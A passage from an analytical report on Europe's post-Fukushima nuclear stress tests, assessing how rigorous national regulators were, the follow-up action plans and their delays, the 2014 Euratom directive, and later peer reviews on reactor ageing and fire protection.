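The Board did not name the countries concerned, but the European Commission's summaries of the 17 country reviews identify several. In France, the operator had only "roughly estimated" its margins for earthquakes. Romania supplied little information about margins or weak points. The reviewers suggested that Sweden carry out a more detailed flood analysis that included cliff edges, and that Slovakia's regulator follow up work to quantify earthquake margins. They told Britain that there was "no satisfactory evidence" of what its plants could withstand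 beyond the design flood.

### Short time and immature methods

The Board suggested two milder explanations for these gaps, that five months was a short time and that there was no consistently recognised method for finding cliff edges. How convincing they are depends on the hazard.

Lack of time is a fair explanation for missing seismic calculations. An operator with no seismic study in June 2011 could hardly have produced one by October, and many countries that showed adequate strength relied on earlier work for their periodic safety reviews. The missing calculations are therefore weak evidence of how hard a regulator worked in 2011, but better evidence of what it had asked of its operators in the decade before. Immature methods are a poor explanation, because the Board described the practices for assessing seismic margins as well established.

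The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) published its guidance on weather hazards in December 2011, after the operators had submitted their final reports, so a regulator who wanted better calculations for extreme weather would have had trouble saying how to do them.

Neither excuse works well for floods. An engineer can assume a higher water level and compare it with the height of doors, vents and cable ducts without any new science. The Board called the exercise practicable and wrote that it "can easily provide valuable insight", and a few countries completed it in the same five months. Most regulators did not insist on it, although it is the part of the stress tests that can best serve as a test of the regulators themselves, if any part can.

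Many regulators did notice, however, and reported that further work was under way or planned. A regulator that received an operator's report in November with no calculation for rising water levels had two months to review everything and report to Brussels. It could send the chapter back and risk missing the deadline, or accept it and demand the calculation later. Accepting it was reasonable as long as the regulator then insisted on getting the calculation.

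### Britain's verdict and the reviewers' verdict

Britain's regulator openly accepted reviews that did not calculate margins in detail. In *European Council "Stress Tests" for UK nuclear power plants*, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (2011) confirmed that the operators had completed adequate reviews "in line with ENSREG specification". The operators had concentrated on showing that their plants met modern standards for design basis events and on finding ways to make them sturdier. The regulator considered this a reasonable strategy in the time available.

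The foreign reviewers were more critical. Besides the missing flood evidence, they found that operators had inferred, rather than quantified, what their plants could withstand in an earthquake, and they urged the regulator to establish "a strong regulatory oversight programme" to address this. They also considered the batteries small compared with those in other countries, and warned operators not to use the slow heating of gas-cooled reactors as a reason not to install permanent emergency equipment.

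But the British regulator had already made much of this criticism itself. Its report listed 19 findings for the operators to act on. One required them to review the margins of all equipment important to safety in a "structured systematic and comprehensive manner" and to look for cliff edges. Another called for a systematic study of how floodwater could enter buildings. The regulator had described incomplete work generously, but it had also published a list of what was missing and required operators to report progress by June 2012. A regulator that mainly wanted to protect its operators would have left out the list. The reviewers confirmed the criticism from outside and added some pressure, but they discovered little that was new.

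The French regulator, ASN, took a different tone. According to the British safety magazine SHP, it said that continued operation of the French plants "requires an increase in their robustness to extreme situations" as soon as possible. ASN also wanted a rapid response force by the end of 2014, with crews able to take over at an accident site within 24 hours. France was among the most demanding countries on improvements, but the reviewers had serious questions about how it estimated its hazards.

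### How rare a flood or earthquake to plan for

The reviewers took an event with a return period of 10,000 years as good practice for a design basis. Almost all countries used at least that for floods and earthquakes, according to the European Commission, but there were exceptions. If a hazard has a return period of T years and the years are independent, the chance of at least one such event in 40 years of operation is

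1 − (1 − 1/T)^40

The table applies this formula to the return periods that the Commission reported.

| Return period (T) | Chance in 40 years | Where it applied in 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 33% | Extreme weather at Belgian plants (approximate) |
| 400 years | 9.5% | Flood protection at Tihange, Belgium |
| 1,000 years | 3.9% | Design earthquake in Romania; statistical part of the French flood method |
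| 4,000 years | 1.0% | Legal standard for the dykes that protect Borssele, Netherlands |
| 10,000 years | 0.4% | The reviewers' benchmark |

The Tihange site, which has three reactors on the river Meuse, was designed to withstand floods with a return period of up to 400 years. Over 40 years, a flood at least that large is about 24 times as likely as a 10,000-year flood. It would not necessarily have caused an accident, because the site had well-protected backup systems as well as mobile pumps and generators. But the reviewers considered the site's margins for a 10,000-year flood relatively low. The planned improvements included better protection for the emergency power supply, so that a flood of that size would not disable safety functions.

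The Commission's summary leaves out whether earlier officials knowingly accepted a 400-year flood as the design basis, so it is unclear whether this counts against the Belgian regulator. Doing so knowingly would have been lax. But they may have approved a water level that they believed to be much rarer, until newer data or methods showed otherwise, as when the estimate for the riverside plant's 10,000-year flood rose from 6 metres to 6.7. In that case the system for reassessing hazards had worked, if slowly. By 2012 Belgium had decided to make the 10,000-year flood the new design basis, and the regulator had prescribed measures in addition to those the operator proposed.

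France's exception was deliberate. French engineers calculated floods statistically only up to a return period of 1,000 years, then added a margin or assumed that several events happened together. ASN argued that nobody could calculate a 10,000-year flood with enough confidence, except for rivers that drain up to about 1,000 square kilometres. This argument is serious, because a figure extrapolated so far beyond the records can be little more than a guess, and a cautious margin on top of a sounder figure may protect a plant just as well. The reviewers recommended comparing the French approach with the methods of other European countries, but did not say that French flood levels were too low.

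The reviewers pressed harder on earthquakes. The French method was deterministic, meaning it started from a chosen reference earthquake and did not calculate how often each level of shaking was likely to occur. Only three French plants (Saint-Alban, Flamanville and Civaux) had a probabilistic study, so for the rest, outsiders had no return period to compare with the 10,000-year benchmark. The reviewers recommended that ASN introduce probabilistic studies for new reactors and for future revisions at existing ones. A technically strong regulator can have good reasons for using a different method from its peers, but this makes its work harder for others to check.

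Romania's design earthquake had a return period of only 1,000 years, which met the international minimum but fell short of current European practice. The plant at Cernavoda may be sturdier than this suggests, because engineers had checked the equipment needed for a safe shutdown against much stronger shaking, with a return period of about 20,000 years. The reviewers were more worried that Romania had not set a level of shaking after which the operator must shut the plant down and inspect it. The nearby Vrancea zone produces an earthquake above magnitude 7.4 about once every 50 years, so one is more likely than not within 40 years of operation. The reviewers called the lack of a set level "a critical issue" and suggested that the regulator consider suitable rules.

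Borssele, the only operating Dutch nuclear power plant, relied on the national dyke system, which had its own legal standard of protection against a 4,000-year flood. The planned reinforcement included extra height that was expected to protect the site against a 10,000-year flood. The reviewers still wanted a thorough check of whether this approach was consistent with the new IAEA guidance.

The IAEA also recommends that plants, even in regions with few earthquakes, be able to withstand ground acceleration of at least 0.1 g, a tenth of the acceleration due to gravity. The Commission named Germany, Lithuania and the Netherlands as countries that did not use this minimum, although Lithuania's reactors had closed and its spent fuel stores met it. The list is probably incomplete, because the reviewers also asked Finland's regulator to consider checking critical equipment against 0.1 g. Strong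 earthquakes are very unlikely in these countries, so the practical danger was small.

The same is true of most of the plants without seismic instruments. Besides the six in Germany, they were Dukovany in the Czech Republic, Borssele, Oskarshamn in Sweden and every plant in Ukraine. The instruments help the operator decide whether it is safe to keep running after a tremor, though they don't make the plant stronger. All these sites planned to install this fairly simple equipment, but only after the Europe-wide review prompted them to.

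### Severe accident guidelines and overdue measures

The reviewers found larger gaps in preparations for an accident in which the fuel melts. Crews need emergency procedures for preventing fuel damage and severe accident guidelines for limiting the consequences if prevention fails. Every country had introduced modern emergency procedures after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in the United States in 1979. In most countries, however, the severe accident guidelines covered only a reactor running at power, and not a reactor opened for refuelling or an accident in the spent fuel pool.

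The European Commission named several countries that lacked complete severe accident guidelines. Germany and Spain were still developing a full set for some plants. Ukraine had none yet, and its emergency procedures covered only reactors at power. Britain's procedures and guidelines needed more work to meet international standards.

According to the Commission's country summary, Neckarwestheim 1 was the only German plant with severe accident guidelines for full power, and it was among the reactors that shut down after Fukushima. German plants had long had much of the equipment needed for a severe accident, including mobile pumps and devices that remove hydrogen without electricity, and the country had also had a nuclear intervention force since 1977. But German crews had less written guidance on using the equipment than crews in Slovenia or the Netherlands.

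The measures had been under discussion for decades, so short deadlines can't explain these gaps. After Three Mile Island, the Swedish government decided that every plant must be able to survive a core melt without casualties or significant ground contamination. Swedish operators developed most of the necessary systems in the 1980s, including filtered vents, which relieve pressure in the containment while holding back most of the radioactive material. In 2012 the Czech Republic, Spain and Britain were still considering such vents. Devices for controlling hydrogen at plants in Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Slovenia and Ukraine, and at Sizewell B in Britain, were designed for lesser accidents, and nobody had shown that they would work in a severe one.

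The European Commission concluded in *The comprehensive risk and safety assessments ("stress tests") of nuclear power plants* (2012) that "in many instances" countries had still not carried out protective measures they had agreed on after the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, 33 and 26 years earlier.

The Commission did not list the measures or say which were binding, so the statement is hard to check case by case. Some designs limit the pressure in other ways, so a missing vent does not always mean that a promise was broken. Hungary planned to keep the molten core inside the reactor vessel, but the reviewers noted that its measures for cooling the containment would be adequate only if this succeeded.

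But the regulators' own report supports the Commission. The Board told ENSREG that some plants were behind on their commitments under WENRA's reference levels, particularly where these required new equipment. It also wrote that some schedules "appear to delay unnecessarily the correction of known SAM [severe accident management] weaknesses". This is probably the harshest sentence in the report, but the Board put it in a technical subsection and didn't name any country. In the executive summary, prompt action on the containment became a finding that "national regulators should consider".

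This is stronger evidence against Europe's regulators as a group than the missing flood calculations are, because the regulators had drawn up the reference levels themselves and had aimed to include them in national rules by 2010.

Regulators had also overlooked some of the same risks. No country had considered a severe accident with molten fuel in a spent fuel pool, and emergency organisations had mostly planned for an accident at one reactor at a time, even on sites with several. Comparing countries is a poor way to find an omission they all share, but the Board noticed these two, helped by the recent accident in Japan.

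### Why reputation was a poor guide

Countries with long experience and well-regarded regulators still had weak points. Sweden was a pioneer in severe accident equipment, but some of its sites lacked procedures for extreme weather warnings, and the reviewers wanted a closer look at what could disable all of a plant's emergency diesel generators at once. Finland had detailed and strict rules on severe accidents, but its Olkiluoto 1 and 2 reactors left very little time to act in a blackout and had no source of cooling fully independent of the sea.

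Some smaller or newer EU members did well in certain areas. Slovenia had severe accident guidelines for every operating state and for the fuel pool, and tested them on a full simulator in exercises lasting up to two and a half days. Hungary had upgraded the Paks plant, originally designed without allowing for earthquakes, to its current seismic standard. It had also made severe accident measures a condition for extending the life of its reactors. In the Netherlands, Borssele's severe accident guidelines were state of the art in 2003, but the plant fell short of the 0.1 g minimum for earthquake design.

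The number of recommendations each regulator received is a misleading basis for ranking them. The European Commission's summary lists two for Germany, two for Switzerland and 17 for Sweden, but six teams visited the countries, and one team could make a single broad recommendation where another made five narrow ones. Germany's missing guidelines are not among its two recommendations, because the summary lists the work on them as a planned improvement. A regulator could therefore shorten its list by announcing a remedy before the reviewers asked for it. That isn't necessarily a trick, since one purpose of the exercise was to get countries to announce remedies.

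### What the visits added

According to the Commission, the plant visits confirmed the earlier analyses and sometimes led to additional recommendations. Its country summaries explicitly attribute new information to a visit in only two cases, and the information was favourable in both.

In Bulgaria, the visiting team commended staff's frequent, regular checks of the provisions for severe accidents as good practice. In Britain, the Office for Nuclear Regulation had asked the operator of Sizewell B in December 2011 only to complete a feasibility study on a filtered vent and better hydrogen protection. By the time of the visit in March, the operator could confirm that it would install both.

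Some of the Dutch recommendations also seem to come from walking through the plant. The reviewers wanted clear labels on the keys to rooms in the protected emergency building, and they suggested keeping the accident procedures where staff would use them. These small details would matter if the lights went out and someone had to find the right key. Reviewers in Luxembourg would not have learned about them from a national report.

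The Romanian news agency Actmedia reported that the reviewers who visited Romania saw satisfactory progress on severe accident guidelines and many equipment changes in a short period. They still wanted the regulator to examine possible weaknesses of the reactors during shutdown.

None of the summaries mentions a visit that found a serious defect the regulator had missed or hidden, but this is weak evidence that no such defects existed. Each team had only a few days in a country and spent only part of that time at a plant, where staff knew it was coming. The Board admitted that the visits gave only a "snapshot" and that it was difficult for reviewers "to obtain a sense of compliance or otherwise" in the time available. Finding a corroded pipe support or a badly anchored electrical cabinet takes a systematic inspection, which the teams had neither the time nor the mandate to carry out.

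Foreign reviewers checked 91 of the 145 EU reactors only on paper. In a question-and-answer text carried by EUbusiness, the Commission answered "Yes" when asked whether all plants had been checked. That was true of the national regulators, who had checked every plant, partly on site.

The visits probably did more to deter regulators from exaggerating than to find problems. A regulator writing its national report in December knew that eight foreign specialists would arrive in March, choose a plant and ask to see things. This may have made some reports franker, including Britain's, with its admission about margins, although nobody can measure by how much.

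### The Board's four findings

The Board's overall judgement was friendly. The exercise had generally complied with the specification, the national analyses "were done well" except for the margins against natural hazards, and all participating countries deserved recognition for serious work. It then reported four main findings to ENSREG:

1. WENRA should develop common guidance on assessing natural hazards, margins and cliff edges.
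2. ENSREG should stress the importance of periodic safety reviews, and of reassessing natural hazards at least every ten years.
3. Regulators should consider the urgent implementation of recognised measures to protect the containment.
4. Regulators should consider measures to prevent accidents caused by natural hazards beyond the design basis and to limit their consequences. Examples were protected emergency equipment and control centres, and rescue teams that could reach a site quickly.

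The evidence supports the findings, but they do not identify any regulator that had done worse than the others. The first finding treats many regulators' failure to apply an agreed instruction as a need for better guidance. That is accurate for extreme weather but generous for floods, since the specification had already explained what to do and a few countries had done it.

The Board made its boldest claim about its own profession in the chapter on natural hazards, where it wrote that "it can be reliably inferred that hazard safety cases are appropriately regulated". A safety case is the operator's documented argument that a plant is safe enough. The Board drew this inference even though it conceded that the national reports did not consistently contain relevant information on regulatory oversight.

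The inference seems to be that regulators must have been doing their job because most plants had a sound design basis for floods and earthquakes. It has some support. Regulators in all 17 countries required periodic safety reviews, which had led to real upgrades, and several regulators had gone further than their operators proposed.

A sound design basis can come from a careful operator, a good reactor supplier or a site on high ground, as well as from regulation. Regulation also produced weaker results, such as the 400-year flood protection at Tihange. To support the word "reliably", the Board would have needed to know how often regulators redid an operator's calculation, rejected one or enforced a deadline. It had this information only for some countries, and it admitted that it had difficulty determining how oversight continued once a plant was in operation. Its source for calling regulators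 "highly pro-active" was the national reports, which the regulators had written themselves. A fair conclusion would have been "probably, in most countries" instead of "reliably".

### Why no plant had to close

The European Commission passed on the national regulators' conclusion that no plant needed to close for technical reasons. It added that practically all plants needed safety improvements and that the tests had identified hundreds of technical upgrades.

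The conclusion rests mostly on compliance with licences, because many countries had not calculated their margins. The Board found no indication that any plant failed to meet its licence, apart from minor deviations that regulators had dealt with in the usual way. But each country set its own licence terms, so a plant protected against a 400-year flood could comply as fully as one protected against a 10,000-year flood.

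No regulator concluded from the stress tests that a plant had to close. The same regulators had allowed the plants to run, and one who announced in 2012 that a reactor was too dangerous to operate would have had to explain why it had been safe enough in 2010. This does not make their conclusion wrong. Closure is a drastic remedy for a low door sill or a small battery, and many of the weaknesses had cheaper fixes that operators could start on within months. Regulators could also suspend a plant without a stress test. German authorities had ordered the country's oldest reactors offline in March 2011, before the tests began. The absence of closures is consistent both with plants that were safe enough to run during repairs and with regulators who were reluctant to overrule themselves.

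## What follow-up and repeat reviews showed, 2012 to 2026

By 2012 the stress tests had identified hundreds of upgrades, and the Peer Review Board had found some plants already late with measures that predated Fukushima. An operator may need years to install an upgrade its regulator has ordered, and during that time outsiders can see whether the regulator enforces the order. The follow-up is therefore some of the better evidence on how rigorous Europe's regulators were, although most of it came from the regulators themselves.

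### The national action plans

ENSREG asked each regulator to publish a national action plan by the end of 2012. The plan had to cover progress on the regulator's own conclusions from the stress tests, the foreign reviewers' recommendations, the advice of a special meeting under the Convention on Nuclear Safety that August, and any other measures the country had decided to take. NS Energy described the plant visits of autumn 2012 as preparation for these plans, which is closer to ASN's explanation than to the Commission's.

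All 17 plans went online in January 2013. Other countries sent in written questions, and the public had just under four weeks to do the same. From 22 to 26 April, 64 experts met in Brussels, where each country presented its plan to the whole meeting. Each pair of rapporteurs wrote up three countries other than their own.

This was a lighter exercise than the 2012 review. According to ENSREG, the experts checked whether each plan answered the recommendations and gave dates, and did not set out to assess individual measures technically. The review could therefore have missed a regulator's approval of a pump that was too small for the job. The rapporteurs did criticise individual countries, saying that some of Bulgaria's actions combined several tasks, that Lithuania's plan did not directly answer comments on its fuel pools, and that France should give greater priority to better filtering of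 radioactive iodine.

The plans included jobs of very different sizes. At the riverside plant in the earlier example, the operator could buy a mobile pump within weeks and raise the sill of the generator room within months. A new generator in a flood-proof bunker would take years, because the operator would first need an up-to-date flood estimate and a design, then the regulator's approval and a manufacturer with free capacity.

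By April 2013 all 17 countries had bought mobile equipment. They expected to finish many of their studies by 2014 and the major modifications between 2015 and 2018. The latest date in any plan was 2020. The table shows eight countries' timetables at that point.

| Country | Planned completion | What the rapporteurs noted |
|---|---|---|
| Lithuania | Almost everything by the end of 2013 | Its reactors had already closed |
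| Belgium | Most by the end of 2013, three measures in 2017, a handful undated | No legally binding orders from the regulator |
| Germany | Remaining work between 2013 and 2015 | No schedule for measures still under discussion |
| Bulgaria | End of 2017 | No interim milestones |
| Czech Republic | End of 2017 | Crucial studies on the containment came late in the plan |
| Finland | Most by the end of 2014, the rest by 2018 | Preference for fixed over mobile equipment |
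| Hungary | End of 2018 | Regulator still had to verify the containment cooling |
| France | 2018, with some work later | An ambitious timetable |

### How far the plans slipped

Countries revised their plans in late 2014, and experts reviewed them at a second workshop in spring 2015, this time concentrating on progress and on the technical reasons for any changed dates. The European Commission reported the results in *On the implementation of the obligations under the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, written for the treaty's 2017 review meeting. Many operators had almost finished, and others had clear schedules for finishing by 2016. Some had postponed particular measures beyond 2020, the latest date in any plan two years earlier.

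ENSREG praised the operators' and regulators' "strong and continuous commitment" but concluded that the rate of upgrading should be "strengthened to target agreed implementation deadlines". In November 2015 the Commission urged member states to finish carrying out the stress test recommendations, according to the European Parliament's summary of its report.

The next clear count, from early 2022, is in the European Commission's report of the same title for the treaty's 2023 meeting. It listed nine member states as finished and five others with 13 open actions between them, most due that year. Outside the EU, Switzerland had finished in 2016, and Britain had submitted its final report in 2017, while still a member.

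Any measure still open in early 2022 was more than a year past the latest date in the 2013 plans, and one originally due in 2015 was more than six years late. In 2026 the European Commission wrote that it planned no more summary reports after those of 2019, 2021 and 2024, but that ENSREG would keep following the countries with open actions, which implies that a few upgrades were still unfinished 15 years after Fukushima. The reporting was also late. In 2015 ENSREG had hoped to publish a progress report in 2017.

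These totals are better than the mild language of 2015 might have suggested. Nine of 14 countries had finished all their actions, and the other five averaged fewer than three open actions each. But the totals don't show how much work remains. The 13 open actions could all be unfinished studies or all be missing generators, and the actions that stay open longest are probably the hardest.

Outsiders also have difficulty following one country's progress over time. Member states had promised an update every two years until they finished. Greenpeace (2021), in a study of eleven plants in nine countries, found that some countries had published several updates since 2015 and others none. A country that had finished would have no reason to publish another update, so a missing one does not prove neglect. But without an update, the public sometimes had to trust that the work was complete.

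### What delay reveals about a regulator

Belgium planned to finish most of its measures in 2013, and the rapporteurs found it mainly on schedule, although its regulator had not issued binding orders. But the operator still had to work out the detailed design of its filtered vents, which are among the larger jobs.

France looks slower, but it had taken on much more work, so ranking the two countries by completion date would favour the one with the smaller programme. France's plan included a "hardened safety core" with an extra generator and a separate emergency water supply for each reactor, and a new crisis centre for each site, all able to survive events well beyond the design basis. Some of this work had to wait for the plants' next periodic safety reviews, after 2018.

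The choice of equipment also affects how soon a country can mark a recommendation as complete. Finland decided against relying heavily on mobile equipment and planned permanent systems, including air-cooled units at Loviisa that keep working if the plant loses its seawater. At Olkiluoto, where a blackout would leave the crew little more than half an hour to act, the operator planned an independent way of pumping water into the reactors, as the Finnish regulator had demanded during the stress tests. A country that relied on mobile pumps could mark a similar recommendation as complete as soon as the pumps arrived.

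Germany had a different reason to be wary of long projects, because it was closing its nuclear plants. An operator that will shut a reactor in six years has little reason to spend four years building a bunker for it. A regulator might reasonably accept a simpler measure that is ready sooner, though a planned closure does not make the reactor any safer in the meantime.

The risk from a delay depends on how well the plant is protected in the meantime. Over a five-year delay, the chance of a flood that meets or exceeds the design flood is about 0.05 percent at a plant protected against the 10,000-year flood. It is about 1.2 percent, or 25 times as high, at a plant protected only against the 400-year flood, as Tihange was in 2012. A regulator with limited staff should therefore concentrate on the plants with the weakest existing protection, even if this leaves more items open elsewhere. Lists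 of completed actions did not show whether regulators did this.

Belgium kept working on the hazards. The Convention on Nuclear Safety's *Country Review Report for Belgium* (2026) records that engineers had completed a probabilistic earthquake study for Doel 4 and Tihange 3, and a probabilistic model of external flooding for Tihange 3. Many countries lacked such earthquake studies in 2011, so this was progress, but it also shows how long it can take before a particular reactor has one.

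Delay on its own is weak evidence against a regulator. The evidence is stronger when the job was simple, the regulator had agreed to the date, and nobody could give a technical reason for missing it. The 2015 workshop was right to ask for those reasons, although an operator that wants to postpone spending can usually find one. Even an inexcusable delay would not show whether the regulator was captured by the industry or just had too few engineers to approve the designs. Finishing on time is also ambiguous, because a regulator can achieve it by requiring very little.

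### What the upgrades cost

Spending might have been a better measure of how much regulators demanded. In October 2012 the European Commission estimated that upgrades would cost €30 million to €200 million per reactor, and €10 billion to €25 billion in all. Casert (2012), in *Report says EU nuclear plants need better safety*, an Associated Press story, quoted the upper total from Commissioner Oettinger. The two ranges do not quite match. For the 132 reactors then operating in the EU, the unit costs give

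132 × €30 million ≈ €4 billion
132 × €200 million ≈ €26 billion

The upper ends agree fairly well. At the lower end, €10 billion is about €76 million per reactor, so the Commission apparently expected few reactors to need only the minimum spending.

There seems to be no published EU-wide total of what operators spent on post-Fukushima upgrades. The Commission's April 2016 overview of nuclear investment covered these upgrades together with investment in running old reactors for longer. The two are hard to separate because some equipment, such as a new diesel generator fitted during a life extension, serves both purposes. Without figures for actual spending in each country, nobody can check whether a regulator that wrote a demanding plan also made its operators pay for it.

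### Reviews outside the EU

ENSREG checked more directly on some of the EU's neighbours. In June 2011 seven countries outside the EU (Armenia, Belarus, Croatia, Russia, Switzerland, Türkiye and Ukraine) told Oettinger they were willing to hold stress tests with a peer review. Switzerland and Ukraine joined the main exercise and both workshops. ENSREG reviewed Armenia in 2016 and Belarus in 2018, and assisted with stress tests in Türkiye. ENSREG does not list Russia among the non-EU countries whose reports it publishes. Participation was voluntary, and a country that changed its mind faced no penalty.

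Armenia and Belarus both wrote national action plans. An ENSREG team independently assessed Armenia's progress at the end of 2019, and another team assessed Belarus's in 2021. A further mission reviewed Armenia's updated plan in November 2025, and ENSREG endorsed the mission's report in March 2026.

Follow-up in EU countries relied mostly on workshops and written updates, so in this respect Armenia got closer attention than France. One reason may be that Armenia had only one plant to check. Reviewers also had less reason to hold back, since Armenian experts were unlikely to review them in turn. But ENSREG had even less influence over Armenia or Belarus than over its own members. The EU could offer money from its €300 million budget for nuclear safety cooperation abroad between 2021 and 2027, but both countries could still decline a recommendation.

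Ukraine sent its last prewar update in November 2021, three months before Russia's full-scale invasion. The stress tests' central question was how long a plant can last without the grid and its generators, which matters whatever causes the power loss, even though nobody wrote the tests with an invasion in mind. Ukraine still took part in the EU-wide review of fire protection, which had begun before the invasion, and published its national report in March 2024, four months after the other countries.

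### The 2014 directive

The EU was changing the law while operators were installing pumps. In March 2011, the European Council had asked for a review of the rules as well as the plants. According to the European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2013), 134 organisations and individuals answered a public consultation, and 76 percent wanted stronger legislation. The nuclear industry was divided.

In an early check of how states had written the 2009 directive into national law, the Commission found them largely compliant but weak on regulators' independence and transparency. It proposed tighter rules on both, together with common EU technical criteria and procedures for verifying that states met them.

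Member states adopted most of the first part in the Council of the European Union's *Council Directive 2014/87/Euratom* (2014), but not common technical criteria such as a minimum return period for floods. The directive requires an objective for new plants of avoiding large releases of radioactive material, and early releases that leave no time for emergency measures outside the site. For existing plants, this objective must be used as a reference for "reasonably practicable" improvements. Each state still decides how to adopt its own safety requirements.

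The rules on independence became more specific. A regulator already had to be separate from bodies that promote or use nuclear energy, and now it may not seek or take instructions from them. It must also have and control its own budget, employ enough qualified staff, have procedures for conflicts of interest, and publish safety information without another body's clearance. These rules would make it harder for an economics ministry to quietly overrule a regulator inside its own building, which the Commission had worried about in 2012. They do less to stop a regulator's staff from adopting the operator's point of view. The preamble mentions the problem of people moving between the industry and the regulator, but calls only for "special attention" to it.

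Several findings from the 2012 stress tests became legal duties, so their effect no longer depends on whether national action plans stay on schedule. Accident procedures and guidelines must cover every operating state, including shutdown, and accidents at several reactors at once. Operators must reassess their plants at least every ten years.

States had until 15 August 2017 to write the directive into national law. The European Commission took formal steps against several that left gaps, and closed seven infringement procedures between 2019 and 2022. It also opened 26 cases under EU Pilot, an informal procedure for sorting out possible breaches. It was harder to judge from legislation whether regulators had enough money and staff. In 2015 the Commission had found generally good compliance with the original directive, but in some cases it was not certain that these resources were adequate.

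### The peer reviews that became law

The directive turned the one-off peer review of 2012 into a regular system. At least every six years, starting in 2017, all member states must assess one safety topic in their own country and invite the others to review the result. Each state must follow up relevant findings and publish reports. Member states must also still invite a foreign review of their regulator at least every ten years, as they had to before the directive.

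The member states were careful about what the Commission could do with the results. Its experts had been among the busiest reviewers in 2012, but the Commission takes part in topical peer reviews "as observer". The preamble adds that the summary report "should not aim to rank the safety of nuclear installations", and that the Commission should, where practicable, tell member states before using the results in its policy documents. This looks like a reply to the Commission's October 2012 report, which had annoyed ASN.

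The amended directive also reduced regular reporting to the Commission. It required national reports only in 2014 and 2020, instead of every three years.

A shorter clause, Article 8e(4), covers a future accident "leading to situations that would require off-site emergency measures", such as an evacuation, "or protective measures for the general public". The country concerned "shall ensure that an international peer review is invited without undue delay".

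Europe had no comparable obligation in 2011. It applies fairly broadly, because the words "would require" seem to cover an accident that warranted an evacuation even if the authorities never ordered one. But the clause does not specify who should carry out the review, what the reviewers may see, or whether anyone must publish the result. The directive also defines an accident as an "unintended event", which would probably exclude sabotage.

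The clause would not have applied to Fukushima, because Japan is not an EU member and so no "Member State concerned" would have had a duty to invite reviewers. Even after an accident inside the EU, only the country concerned would have to invite them, and other countries would not have to submit their own plants for review. Repeating the stress tests would therefore still need a political decision like the one of March 2011.

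### The first topical review: ageing

The first topical peer review examined how operators deal with the ageing of reactors. Nineteen countries took part: 16 EU members, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine. According to ENSREG's *Topical Peer Reviews*, reviewers, other experts and civil society sent more than 2,300 questions on the national reports, and about 140 experts spent a week discussing them in May 2018.

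The review identified four problems that called for work at the European level:

- overall programmes for managing ageing
- concealed pipework, which inspectors cannot easily reach
- reactor pressure vessels, the steel vessels that hold the fuel
- concrete containment structures

Slow, hidden deterioration of this kind had largely escaped the stress tests, which mostly took the condition of a plant's pipes for granted.

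Countries published action plans on ageing in September 2019 and updated them in 2021 and 2023. Progress varied again. ASN says France's part in the exercise ended with a closing report in 2021. In 2026, according to the European Commission, ENSREG was still monitoring countries with open actions, though it had issued its final summary.

### The second topical review: fire

ENSREG chose fire protection as the next topic in November 2020, partly because the post-Fukushima assessments had not covered it. Its *2nd Topical Peer Review Summary Report* appeared four and a half years later, in May 2025. The stress tests had taken eleven months from the agreed specification to the peer review report. Without an accident in the news, regulators could take more time to prepare and consult.

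| | Stress tests | Ageing | Fire protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 2011–2012 | 2016–2018 | 2021–2025 |
| Countries | 17 | 19 | 22 |
| Written questions | 2,014 | over 2,300 | over 2,600 |
| Questions per country | 118 | about 121 | about 118 |
| Site visits | Power plants in every country | None | Selected research reactors |

The number of questions per country hardly changed, but the figures measure slightly different things. The 2012 total includes only reviewers' questions, while the later totals also include questions from the public and other interested groups. Each later review also covered only one topic, while the stress tests covered three.

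The 22 countries in the fire review were 18 EU members, Switzerland, Türkiye, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. Regulators nominated 48 experts and rapporteurs, compared with 80 reviewers in 2012. The fire review had a wider scope than the 2012 review because the directive also covers research reactors, fuel factories and waste stores at nuclear sites.

That was too many installations to review one by one, so each regulator used a method from WENRA to select a sample that was meant to represent the country's other installations. A regulator might be tempted to choose its best-kept plants, so the review's team leaders checked each selection and the reasons for it before the national reports were complete.

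The Board found no critical deficiencies in the fire protection strategies of the installations within its scope. The reviewers, like those of 2012, gave no grades. They identified 54 areas for improvement in individual countries, about two and a half per country, as well as 38 examples of good performance and three challenges for Europe as a whole.

Some of the improvements were already on the regulators' own lists. According to Becker (2025), in *Topical Peer Review II on Fire Protection*, a report for a network of campaign groups, the reviewers picked out only one weakness in Bulgaria, the need to replace fire detectors at the Kozloduy plant. Bulgaria had already disclosed this in its national report, with the work planned by 2027. As with Britain's flood margins in 2012, foreign experts gave some support to a finding the regulator had already made.

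### Why fire's share of the risk was so hard to explain

The most puzzling result is how widely estimates of fire's contribution to the risk of a reactor accident vary. Engineers estimate how often each possible cause, such as a fire or a burst pipe, would damage the reactor core, then add up the frequencies. Becker's summary of the Board's report puts fire's share of the total between 1 and 60 percent. The spread appeared even between reactors of similar design, and the national reports did not contain enough information to explain it.

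A high share does not necessarily mean poor fire protection. Suppose that at each of two plants, fire would damage the core once in a million years of operation. At the first, all other causes together would also damage it once in a million years, so fire accounts for half the risk. At the second, other causes would damage it 99 times in a million years, so fire accounts for 1 percent. Fire protection is equally good at both plants, but the second is 50 times as likely to suffer core damage overall.

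The calculations also depend on assumptions. A team that assumes every cable in a burning room fails at once will report a higher fire risk for that room than a team that works out how long each cable would survive.

Three plants show why fire risk is hard to compare. Kozloduy 5 in Bulgaria and the reactors at Temelín in the Czech Republic are of the same Russian design. Fire accounts for 8 percent of the core damage frequency at Kozloduy 5 and about 13 percent of the fuel damage frequency, a slightly different measure, at Temelín. At Dukovany, an older Czech plant, fire's share is about 20 percent, but the total core damage frequency is only 3.42 per million years, so fire contributes about 0.7 per million years. Without the totals for Kozloduy 5 and Temelín, nobody can tell which of the three plants has the lowest fire risk.

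The regulator's staff may know exactly why one plant's figure is 60 percent, even though the national report doesn't explain it. But the national reports were meant to let foreign experts judge such figures, and here the experts couldn't. They would have had difficulty telling a regulator that had checked every line of its operator's fire calculation from one that had never questioned it. The 2012 reviewers had much the same trouble with flood and earthquake margins, and more than a decade of cooperation had not solved it.

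### What is still to come

ENSREG's *EU-level reports TPR II* lists a separate document of the Board's lessons learned and dates the European and national action plans on fire protection to 2025–26. The European Commission had expected the national plans in 2025. The 54 areas for improvement show what reviewers asked for, but they will show very little about what operators changed until regulators have reported on the plans for a few years.

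In its summary report, the Board said the visits to research reactors were valuable because reviewers could see how fire protection worked in practice. It was less happy with public participation. Many outsiders joined the opening event in 2021, but interest fell in the later stages, although the organisers had expected the topic of fire safety to attract attention.

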